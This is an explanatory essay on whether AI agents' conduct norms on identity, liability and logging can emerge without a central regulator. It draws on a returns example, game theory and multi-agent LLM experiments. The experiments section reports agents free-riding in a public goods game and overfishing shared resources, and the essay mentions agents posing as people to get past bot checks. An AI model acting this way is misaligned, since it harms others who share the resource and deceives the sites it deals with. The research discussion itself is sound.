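# Whether Conduct Norms for AI Agents Can Emerge Without a Central Regulator

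## AI agents and the rules in question

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions toward a goal, such as browsing, buying, sending messages or calling other software, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Conduct norms for AI agents are shared expectations about how they should behave toward the websites, shops and people they deal with, with some consequence for breaking them. Most of the argument concerns how an agent identifies itself, who pays when it makes a mistake, and what records are kept of its actions. The question is whether firms, standards bodies, insurers and users can settle these matters among themselves, without a single regulator. It has precedents. Philosophers and economists have long studied conventions that nobody enforces, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that run their own fisheries and irrigation systems,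 and engineers wrote the internet's protocols largely without orders from any government.

A system is an agent because it works in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also pause the loop until a person approves the next step.

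### A returned purchase

Suppose a user has bought a coat and a pair of boots from an online shop where she has an account. The boots don't fit, so she tells her personal agent to send them back. Even this routine errand involves five parties.

The user gives the instruction. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent she relies on. Meta, for example, provides Muse, which it launched in the US in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a system that can open a browser, fill out forms and send email for its user, and that keeps working after she closes the app. The model developer trains the model inside the agent. Meta also trains the model in Muse, but other providers build on a model that another company trained, so a mistake may start with a firm the user has never dealt with. The shop is the counterparty, a term that covers any website, merchant,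 person or other agent that the user's agent deals with. The payment firm moves the money. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet that belongs to the payments company Stripe. Where a shop doesn't accept Link, Stripe issues the agent a single-use card for the approved purchase, so Muse never receives the user's own payment details.

Bodies outside the transaction publish the formats these parties use to communicate. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is open to anyone, writes most internet protocol standards. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation, develops web standards. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the nonprofit Linux Foundation (2025) announced on 9 December 2025, is meant to be a neutral host for shared agent software, and its leading members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None of the three can order a shop or an agent provider to do anything.

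To return a purchase, an agent needs the order record, and a shared format can help. Google and Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol with several large retailers so that an agent could deal with many merchants without a custom connection to each. In the protocol's *Order Capability*, an order record holds the items, the shipments and a list of later "adjustments" such as refunds and returns. The specification reserves a permission for cancelling and returning, but the only request it defines is one that reads the order. Shopify's *Order MCP*, a working version of the same capability, likewise offers agents only a tool that fetches an order. To make the return, the agent has to follow a link to the shop's own page, sign in as a person would and look for the returns form. According to Link's help pages, some sites block automated purchases with bot detection or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles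 meant to tell people from software. A site that blocks an agent at the checkout may well block it at the returns form too.

At this point the shop has to ask who the agent is and whom it acts for. It sees automated traffic on a customer's account, which could come from the customer's own agent or from a thief with her password. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work*, a website has no reliable way to tell an authorised shopping agent from a fraudulent bot. Proof of the agent's identity would also not establish its authority. Even if the shop could confirm that Muse was running the session, it would not know from this that the user wants to return the boots.

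Businesses have reacted to AI agents in opposite ways. EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction* reports that Target, the US retailer, lets customers authorise agents on their accounts, with permissions that can include "placing and returning orders". The restaurant booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). In Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming* (2026), Matt Maher of the research firm M7 Innovations says agents struggle to complete purchases because of security protocols, missing standards and retailers that block outside agents.

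Suppose the agent does get in, misreads the order and returns the coat, which sells out before the user notices. Under Target's *Terms & Conditions*, anything an authorised agent does on the account counts as authorised by the customer. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* similarly make the user responsible for the agent's transactions, even when "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations" caused them, unless the fault was a technical failure of Stripe's own. Meta advertises that Link's purchase protections extend to Muse, with free cover for lost or damaged goods and no-fee returns on eligible purchases. That would help a user whose agent bought the wrong coat, but it seems to do much less for one whose agent returned the right coat. Mastercard treats it as an open question whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should pay to correct a wrong order, and says it is working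 out the answer with a coalition that includes the AI platforms.

If the user and the shop disagree about the coat, several parties each hold part of the evidence. The shop has its order log, though the Universal Commerce Protocol only recommends that merchants add new entries without changing old ones. Stripe can show the total the user approved at purchase. Target would look at the permissions in force at the time and at "relevant evidence of authorization". Only the conversation with the agent shows whether she wrote "boots" or "coat". Muse gives its user a complete trail of its past and planned actions, but that trail sits on a cloud machine provided by Meta, which has a stake in the answer. Meta also plans a version in which only the user holds the encryption key, so Meta cannot read the conversation. The user, who also has a stake, could then decide whether anyone else sees it.

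### Conventions, norms, standards, contracts and laws

The things people call rules hold for different reasons. A convention is a regularity that each party prefers to follow as long as the others do, so it needs no enforcer. For example, software projects put their instructions for AI coding agents in a file named AGENTS.md. Almost any name would do if everyone used it, but a project that chose a different one would find that agents missed its instructions, and would have good reason to change back.

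A conduct norm is a rule that someone stands to gain by breaking. One candidate is "ask the user before spending her money." An agent that skips the question finishes sooner and annoys people less, so there has to be some penalty for breaking the norm. Muse asks before it makes a purchase, and Stripe reserves the right to refuse a transaction if it reasonably believes the user did not approve the amount. The norm may not last in this form. EMARKETER cites an Ipsos poll in which 52% of US adults said they would let their agent choose and buy something without asking for final approval. The Agentic AI Foundation envisions purchases in which the shopper sets a price limit once, the agent buys within it without asking, and a signed record ties the purchase to the limit.

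A technical standard is a published specification that lets independently built systems work together. For example, the order record in the Universal Commerce Protocol specifies how a shop should write down a return so that any agent can read it. It doesn't require the shop to accept the return, or anyone to use the format. People follow a standard by convention, because everyone else uses it, or because a contract or law requires it.

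A contract rule binds those who agreed to it, and a court can enforce it. Target's clause about authorised agents is a contract rule between Target and its customer. It does not bind Meta, whose agent clicked, unless Meta has also signed an agreement.

Law binds people whether or not they agreed to it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, recognises that "electronic agents" can form contracts. Its drafters finished it in 1999, with much simpler software in mind, but Stripe still relies on it. Stripe's users accept that their AI agent is an electronic agent under that act or similar ones, and that they are bound by its purchases.

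The same rule can take several of these forms at once. Asking before a purchase is a design choice at Meta and a contract term at Stripe, and a legislature could make it a statute. The form matters because a rule that depends on goodwill fails in different circumstances from one that a court will enforce.

### What "without a central regulator" leaves in place

A central regulator here means one public body with authority to set and enforce the rules for all agents in a jurisdiction. Asking whether norms can emerge without one removes only that body. Contract law still applies, and courts can still enforce Target's clause or strike it down. Specialised agencies, such as a consumer protection authority or a banking supervisor, still deal with agents, but only where they enter the agency's own field. Governments also buy software, and a ministry that wants detailed logs from an agent can require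 them in the tender. The firms' own documents leave room for public authority. Target decides disputes partly by "applicable law", and Stripe's terms on refunds give way where the law requires. Rules that arise bottom-up, meaning from the choices and agreements of the parties themselves, therefore develop under conditions that public authority has already shaped.

The amount of shared authority varies from one interaction to the next. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum shared governance that can be assumed among the agents involved. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with an agreed set of rules. In open environments, agents work over public infrastructure with "no central governing authority", and any governance is polycentric, meaning that several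 overlapping and partly independent centres make the rules. These categories were designed for agents that deal with other agents, but they also apply quite well to an agent using a shop's returns page. A user who has granted the right permissions sends her agent into something like a federated setting at Target, while the same errand at an unfamiliar shop that has never published anything about agents takes place in an open environment.

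Some people doubt that a central regulator could govern how AI agents behave. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* uses Anthropic's definition of agents, "models using tools in a loop", and points out that the parts are ordinary. Capable models are plentiful, and some run on a person's own machine. The loop and most of the tools are small programs. The Lab concludes that agents are hard to regulate because they are a technique, like calculus, and not a service, like Uber. It places its hopes in open protocols, shared languages that different software projects use to work together. Nobody could force a network to adopt the internet's protocols, but a network had to use them to communicate with the others. The Lab treats protocols as part of architecture, which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig counted as one of four separate forces that regulate behaviour, along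 with markets, laws and social norms.

The argument is good for an agent that someone assembles at home. It is much weaker for Muse, a service that runs on Meta's cloud, because a regulator could contact Meta. Stripe already treats the two cases differently. When Stripe sends a user's financial account data to a third-party agent, the agent must belong to a registered recipient that has accepted Stripe's terms. When the user hosts the agent herself, Stripe's responsibility for the data ends once it issues a credential to her device.

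### Three tests

Whether norms can emerge is too broad a question for a yes or no answer. It divides into three narrower questions, and a rule can do well on one and badly on another.

A rule exists only if there is a text in force or a steady practice, and some consequence for ignoring it. A press release that promises to develop principles does not count. Some rules on shopping agents meet this test. Target changed its terms on 22 March 2026, according to TechSpot, and no regulator for agents had to order the change.

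For a norm to emerge, the parties' rules need not be identical, since two formats that translate cleanly into each other will do. But an agent that meets a different rule at every shop has no norm to follow. Target and Resy disagree on whether agents may enter at all. There is no common format either. The Agentic AI Foundation concedes that no single protocol covers a full purchase across the web, and Stripe, Visa, American Express and Mastercard have each built their own limited card credential for agents. There is more agreement on losses than one might expect. Target and Stripe, though quite different businesses, both make the user bear losses from the agent's mistakes. PayPal judges sellers' claims for protection by the transaction itself, whether a person or an AI started it, which is at least compatible with that approach.

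A rule can be judged by whether it is followed and whether it is fair to people who had no part in writing it. The test of whether it is followed is what agents and firms do when they would gain by breaking it, and signatures are poor evidence of that. Fairness is harder to measure, but one can at least ask who bears the burden, whether they had any say, and whether they would have reason to accept the rule if asked. The user with the missing coat accepted two sets of terms that made her responsible for her agent's errors, and she drafted neither. The terms put none of the loss on the agent provider, the party best placed to fix the misreading. Rules can also affect people who never agreed to anything, such as diners who find that other people's agents have taken every table.

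## Which rules can hold without an enforcer

A rule can hold without an enforcer if nobody gains by breaking it while the others keep it. If somebody gains, something else, such as the loss of future business, has to outweigh the gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents these gains in a small table. One party picks a row and the other a column, and each cell gives the row party's payoff followed by the column party's.

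The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977) that certain types of norm are possible solutions to problems that certain types of situation create. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, gives Ullmann-Margalit's main examples. Norms of driving solve a coordination problem, norms of honour solve a prisoner's dilemma, and norms of private property belong to situations of inequality.

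### Any shared format will do

Suppose a personal agent and a shop have to exchange messages about a return. They can use either of two formats, which work equally well and which neither party owns. All that matters is that they use the same one.

| | Shop uses format A | Shop uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses format A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent uses format B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two agents both use A, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both use B. David Lewis based his account of convention on situations like this in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes that account as arguably still the received view. For Lewis, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, and everyone prefers that all conform so long as nearly all do. There must also be another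 regularity that they would have followed just as willingly if the others had. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that each member knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The requirement of an alternative reflects the idea that conventions are "up to us", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in most philosophical treatments. For example, shaking hands, bowing and kissing on the cheek all work as greetings, but a group has to settle on one.

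The table gives no reason to pick A over B. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often solve this problem by choosing the option that stands out, which he called a focal point. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station's only advantage was that each person expected the other to think of it. For software, the default setting in a popular toolkit could be a focal point.

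Formats are rarely equally good, and the better one can lose if too few people use it. Suppose two parties earn 3 each if both use A, 2 each if both use B, and nothing if they use different formats. If a share *p* of the population uses A and parties meet at random, a user of A earns 3*p* on average and a user of B earns 2(1 − *p*). A does better when 3*p* > 2(1 − *p*), so it spreads once more than 40% of the population uses it. At 30%, a user of A earns 0.9 and a user of B earns 1.4, so people who can switch freely will abandon A.

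If translation software lets a mismatched pair earn 1 each, A needs to start with only a third of the population to spread. If it lets them earn 2 each, as much as two users of B, A spreads from any starting share. So when rival formats translate well, they are much less of a problem and an early lead matters less.

### Each firm prefers its own format

Now suppose two firms have each designed a format. Both would rather share a format than fail to connect, but each earns more if they both use its own.

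| | Firm 2 uses format A | Firm 2 uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses format A (its own)** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 uses format B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Stripe, Visa, American Express and Mastercard, each with its own card credential for agents, are probably in something like this position.

If the firms settle on A, firm 2 would have preferred B, but it won't switch alone because its payoff would fall from 2 to 0, so the rule needs no enforcer once it exists. Agreeing on a rule is harder than in pure coordination. If neither firm knows what the other will do, the balanced outcome is for each to insist on its own format 60% of the time, because at that rate the other firm does equally well with either choice. The two then fail to connect 52% of the time, and each earns 1.2 on average. Either firm would do better to accept the other's format and earn 2, but each would rather the other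 gave way. A side payment, a neutral format or one firm's sheer size can end the standoff.

The loser of such a contest may be stuck with the result for a long time. Ullmann-Margalit's norms of partiality concern a related case, in which the status quo favours one side and the norm helps to preserve it. Sunstein (2015), in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, still finds her treatment of coordination and the prisoner's dilemma convincing but thinks her account of norms of partiality needs much more work.

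### Each gains by breaking the rule

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. Suppose the rules require a company that provides agents to identify them truthfully, and a shop to offer agents the same prices as people. The provider gains if its agents pose as people, and the shop gains if it quietly charges agents more.

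| | Shop keeps the rule | Shop breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Provider breaks the rule** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they deal only once, both break the rule and earn 1. Repeated dealing can change this. Suppose each side keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and after that breaks it for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a party gives to the next dealing compared with the present one. It is below 1 because the party may be impatient and because the next dealing may never happen. Keeping the rule earns 3 every time, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it earns 5 now and 1 every time afterwards, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the rule is at least as good when

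δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a party gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from a successful cheat and the payoff from the bad outcome that follows. Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two parties who each expect the other to cheat will both cheat at any value of δ. Ostrom's field evidence comes from communities that cooperated in roughly these conditions, and researchers have begun to run similar games with AI agents in the laboratory.

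One obstacle to cooperation among AI agents is that many of their dealings are one-off. If the chance of another dealing is only 40%, δ cannot exceed 0.4 and the rule fails. But that chance depends on whether the party is taken to be the user or the company behind the agent. A user may return boots to a particular shop once in her life, while Meta's agents may visit that shop thousands of times a day. Meta could therefore lose a lot from a bad reputation there, while someone who assembled an agent at home would have almost nothing to lose.

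Breaches may also go unseen, as when a shop quotes agents a higher price. If the other party notices a breach with probability *d*, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(1 + *d*). When half of all breaches are noticed, δ must be at least 0.67, and when a tenth are, it must be at least 0.91. If nobody ever notices, repeated business cannot sustain the rule.

New identities are a worse problem because an agent banned by a shop can escape the punishment by returning under a new name. If the name costs nothing, the agent can cheat every time and earn 5 instead of 3, whatever the value of δ. Cheating becomes unprofitable only if a new identity costs at least 2/δ, a little more than the 2 gained from each cheat. The cost could be a deposit, a registration fee, or a period in which shops offer newcomers worse terms. Any of these also burdens honest newcomers.

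### Punishing those who fail to punish

Other people can punish a cheat even if the victim never meets the cheat again. But punishing usually hurts the punisher, so each bystander would rather leave it to someone else. A shop that bans a popular agent for misbehaving elsewhere loses sales, while all the other shops benefit from the ban.

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that a norm could survive without a central enforcer if people also punished those who failed to punish, a practice he called a metanorm. He tested this in a computer simulation with 20 players. In each round, each player can cheat, which gains them 3 points and takes 1 from every other player. Each of the others has some chance of seeing the cheating, and those who see it can give up 2 points to make the cheater lose 9. Players differ in how boldly they cheat and how readily they punish. After every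 four rounds, the program copies the more successful strategies into a new generation, with small random changes. Under these rules the norm tends to collapse, because players who never punish avoid that 2-point loss. Axelrod then let players punish anyone who had seen cheating and done nothing, with the same point losses for punisher and punished. Cheating became rare in all five of his runs, each 100 generations long.

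Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times, for a million generations each. After 100 generations they too found the norm in place almost every time, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once cheating is rare, the only breaches left are the ones that hardly anyone is likely to see. A player who sees one and lets it pass is unlikely to be caught, so the players who punish least start to do best. When punishment has become rare enough, bold cheaters do better again. Galan and Izquierdo also thought Axelrod's penalties for failing to punish were unrealistically harsh. When they cut both those penalties and the payoff a player loses by imposing them to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly.

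Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod. The two replications may conflict less than they appear to, since Galan and Izquierdo reproduced Axelrod's result over the period he simulated. But their results give good reason to doubt that metanorms alone can sustain a norm indefinitely. Counterintuitively, they also found that raising the gain from cheating from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in nearly every run, because steady temptation gave players constant practice in punishing.

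A rule about records that matter only in the occasional dispute would get very little of that practice.

### Records of who has cheated

Punishment also requires information. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled traders who never meet the same partner twice and know nothing of a partner's past. They proved that such traders cheat at every opportunity. Their remedy draws on the medieval "law merchant", a body of commercial rules, and on the trade fairs of Champagne.

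The model adds a judge who has no power to collect debts. Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other side has any unpaid judgments. If the other side then cheats, the trader can pay to complain, but only if he checked beforehand. The judge awards damages, which the cheat may refuse to pay. A refusal goes on the record, and every later trader who checks will decline to deal honestly with the cheat. Cheats therefore pay the damages so that others will keep dealing honestly with them. Traders check because they can't complain otherwise, and their checking also protects everyone else.

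The judge's services cost money, which raises the threshold for honest trade. The model uses the game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 on a different scale. If a check costs half the profit of an honest deal, a complaint costs the same, and half of any damages is lost in transfer, honest trade requires a δ of at least 0.67 instead of 0.5. Software can make checks very cheap, and if they cost 1% of the profit and complaints are also cheap, the threshold falls to about 0.503. A shared register of agents and their unpaid claims would in principle work at almost no cost per deal if the names in it are hard to replace.

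The Champagne fairs are poor evidence that records and boycotts were ever enough to enforce contracts, though the theorem by Milgrom and colleagues still shows that they could be under stated conditions. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) found in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. In their account, the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* notes further doubts about whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. Even Milgrom and colleagues describe fairs that controlled who came and went and locked up cheats.

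The judge may also be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist a judge who threatens to damage an honest trader's reputation, because a judge who does this loses their fees. They expect bribes from traders who want to hide unpaid judgments to be a bigger problem. The operator of a private register of agents would face the same temptation whenever a large provider had a bad record.

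### Agreement on what counts as a breach

Milgrom and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on what cheating is. In 2012, Weingast and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, published a model that drops this assumption. Suppose a shop earns 2 a month from each of two buyers and can save 3 by sending one of them shoddy goods. If only the cheated buyer stays away the next month, the shop loses 2 and comes out ahead. If both stay away, it loses 4, more than it saved. A boycott therefore works only if the other buyer joins, and buyers have different ideas about what counts as cheating.

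Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or acceptable but has no enforcement power. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that applies their theory to AI, such an institution can coordinate punishment only if its classifications are stable, general, clear and neutral. The unharmed buyer joins the boycott because staying out would signal that she no longer supports the scheme. The shop would then stop fearing boycotts, and she would lose her own protection.

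The user's missing coat shows why classification matters for agents. One shop might treat the mistaken return as misconduct by the agent, while another might blame a vague instruction. Shops that disagree about this cannot punish the same providers, even if they share perfect records. The Knight essay argues that AI agents will need both to consult such classifications as they act and to help punish misconduct, for instance by refusing to deal with a firm that breaks the law. Otherwise, as agents replace human customers, firms would have less reason to behave well.

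It is easier to explain how a shared classification survives than where it comes from. *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order* (2017), which discusses two books that explain law through self-interest, argues that game theory can show that compliance serves people's interests but cannot predict which legal system will emerge or what form it will take. The Hadfield and Weingast model is open to the same objection, since it starts with the institution already in place. For AI agents, this leaves out the hardest part, which is getting rival firms to accept one classifier. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Blogging the ARPS* (2014), a commentary on a later paper by Hadfield and Weingast, argues that they give too little weight to corruption among judges and officials.

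### Where identification, liability and logging fall

Each of the three matters contains more than one rule, and the rules fall into different situations.

| Rule | Situation |
|---|---|
| A common format for stating an agent's identity | Coordination with conflicting interests |
| Stating that identity truthfully | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A known answer to who pays for an agent's mistake | Coordination with conflicting interests |
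| Taking care to avoid mistakes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A common format for logs | Pure coordination |
| Keeping full logs and showing them in a dispute | Prisoner's dilemma with breaches that are hard to see |

The theory predicts a contest over identification formats that ends with one winner or with good translation between several. Getting agents to identify themselves truthfully is harder, because sites that block agents turn away honest ones and may let disguised ones through. Large providers that deal with the same shops every day should be willing to identify their agents, particularly if shops give them better access in return. Home-made agents mostly won't identify themselves unless a new identity costs something.

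Every side does better with a known liability rule than with a new argument over each mistake, but each would like someone else to pay. A clear rule is therefore likely to appear early and to favour whoever drafts the terms. Target's and Stripe's terms already fit this prediction, so they can't be used to test it. A better test is whether losses move to agent providers when the customer is a large company that can bargain, but stay with users who are consumers. Neither outcome would give providers much reason to prevent errors that consumers pay for.

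Logging looks the least promising. Firms have little reason to fight over a file format, but a full log costs money to keep and may become evidence against the firm that kept it. A missing entry usually comes to light only in a dispute, so the chance of detection is low and the threshold for cooperation is high. The law-merchant model suggests making the log a condition of something the firm wants, such as a refund, an insurance payout or a large contract, just as a trader must check his partner's record before he can complain. If firms keep full logs and hand them over without such incentives, the theory is wrong about logging.

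## Experiments on norms among AI agents

Researchers can test parts of this theory directly, because they can cheaply create a population of AI agents, give it a game and see which habits form. In these experiments, agents easily agree on an arbitrary name, but they follow rules much less reliably when doing so requires them to give something up.

### The naming game

The best-known experiment, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), uses the naming game, a standard test of how a group without a leader settles on a word. Each population has 24 agents running on the same language model. At each step, two agents drawn at random each pick a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Before choosing, an agent sees a record of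 its last five meetings, with both agents' choices and its score. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points. They did not tell it that it belonged to a population, and they offered no reward for agreement across the group.

At first the agents mostly failed to match, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter pulled ahead, and soon every agent used it. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet converged by round 15, after at most a few dozen meetings per agent, while groups running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 groups converged about as fast with 200 agents, and they also converged when choosing from all 26 letters. After a match, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its choice 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time, so a letter with a small lead kept its users and gained others.

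Which letter a group adopts depends partly on a bias in how agents respond to their history. Offered only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose each about half the time in 10,000 trials, yet the group settled on M in all 40 runs. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, next chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, the same history led it to choose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated meetings amplify this bias, and testing an agent with an empty memory would miss it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups were less lopsided, splitting 26 to 14.

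Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models respond to every possible memory, then used the records to simulate large populations and study the effect of group size. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings.

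*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes that, above the threshold, such a regularity is not a norm, because repeated runs never produce a different one. Lewis's requirement that a convention have an alternative raises much the same doubt, though in some cases the other word would also be stable if a population could reach it. In practice, how a developer trains a model may determine the convention that very many copies of it adopt.

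### How many holdouts overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a committed minority can overturn a convention. They started with a population that fully agreed on one of two names, then added agents that always use the other. If this minority is larger than a critical size, everyone switches; otherwise the population stays mixed. The table gives the number of committed agents needed to overturn the name that groups tend to favour, and the number needed to overturn the one they tend to abandon.

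| Model | Population | To overturn the favoured name | To overturn the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups dropped the weaker name without being pushed to. Each experiment had only three to ten runs, so the numbers are approximate.

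People behave more uniformly, at least in the closest comparable experiment. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs tried to give the same name to a pictured face, earning money when they matched and losing money when they didn't. Once a group had a convention, confederates of the researchers began to push a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, the difference between failure and success was a single confederate.

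A person who knew exactly what everyone else did would switch only when about half the group had switched. A quarter can be enough because people judge by their recent meetings. Some happen to meet several confederates in a short time, switch, and then spread the new name themselves. In Centola and colleagues' model, the tipping point rises as people remember more meetings but stays below half even when they remember more than 100. The researchers do not expect 25% to hold everywhere, and the results for AI agents give no reason to expect a fixed number either.

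The holdouts in these experiments had no stake in which name won. A large agent provider might have a stake in which format wins, and it can write its preferred format into every agent it runs. The experiments suggest that such a provider could shift a whole population to its format while running well under half of the agents, but only if the others adapt as freely as agents do in the game. Some software is less flexible, such as a shop's checkout system, which doesn't change format after one failed order.

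### Mixed models and limited contacts

Agents on the open web run on many different models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed a large, a medium and a small model from one family in a population of 24, with eight agents of each. They filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label particular to its model, so the three groups began in complete disagreement. They offered no reward for agreeing. In all seven families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models competed, the larger won 81% of the runs for Claude 5 and 67% for GPT-5. They attribute this to stronger models repeating the majority label in their memory more consistently, and so switching labels less often. Three models of similar size from different families won roughly equal shares. If developers left agents to choose formats for themselves,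 the result might therefore depend on whose model was most capable, regardless of which format was best.

In these games any two agents can meet, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, let each of 16 agents deal only with three fixed neighbours. Pairs still learned to match, succeeding in 85% to nearly 100% of meetings by the end, depending on the network and the length of memory. But several names often survived. Where neighbours tended to deal with one another, clusters settled on different names, and the agents that linked clusters did worst because their partners had incompatible habits. A personal agent that visits shops in many industries would be in the same position as these linking agents, while a shop whose usual partners all share one format would rarely have this problem.

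### Sharing a resource

Agents lose nothing by matching names, but when they share a resource, each gains by taking more. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim to test language models on this problem. As *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes it, a lake holds up to 100 units of fish, the agents choose their catches simultaneously, and the remaining fish double before the next round. From a full lake, five agents can take 10 units each indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 units remain, the lake recovers to 50, and the same catches empty it in the next round. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, and most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

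In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents play a public goods game, deciding how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. Each round they can join a group whose members may punish one another, at a cost to the punisher, or a group without punishment. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, became free-riders. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), summing up earlier experiments, likewise finds that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

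Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, suspected that models that are told a game's payoffs may retrieve a strategy from their training, so they left the payoffs out. Each round, an agent decides how hard to fish and must eat a fixed amount. It sees how a few others have done and may punish one of them at its own expense. Every agent then proposes a rule in plain language, the group votes, and the winning rule goes to everyone for the next round. A run ends when the fish run out, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

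The researchers tested seven models, with ten runs per condition. They gave the agents altruistic, selfish or mixed starting beliefs, and let the fish regrow slowly or quickly. Only DeepSeek-R1 came close to lasting cooperation. With fast regrowth, its groups often reached the 50-round limit and lasted significantly longer than those of any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting beliefs. Some altruistic groups, mostly running on smaller models, fished so little that a member starved. With slow regrowth, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did better with altruistic beliefs, while the smaller models collapsed early regardless. Since DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, perhaps reasoning hurts cooperation when an agent can calculate that free-riding pays, and helps when it has to work out how the lake behaves.

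Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up for three of the models. Groups that could neither learn from their peers' results nor vote lasted 16 rounds on average. Selfish groups that could vote, but not learn from their peers, lasted 38. Learning from peers without a vote was often unstable, because agents could end up imitating whoever was profiting from overfishing. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's claim that a group needs a common public answer to what counts as a breach. But the researchers designed the voting procedure and ran it every round, while rival firms would first have to agree on one. The evidence on punishment is weaker, because Gupta and colleagues isolated its effect only in a simulation with simple rule-based programs, where cooperation collapsed faster without punishment.

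Even a group with a voting procedure may reject a rule it needs. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a version of GovSim wrote their own laws as short computer programs and voted on them. In the hardest setting, fishing could not support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that removed a member but almost never passed them. Firms may have similar trouble adopting any rule that has an obvious loser.

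### What the games leave out

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the naming game may show only that models have read about such games. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat the same name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in their *Reply*, point out that the models took it for a game between two players. If the agents had kept repeating the name from their first match, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different names and the group would not have converged. Agents following a script would also have ignored the committed minority.

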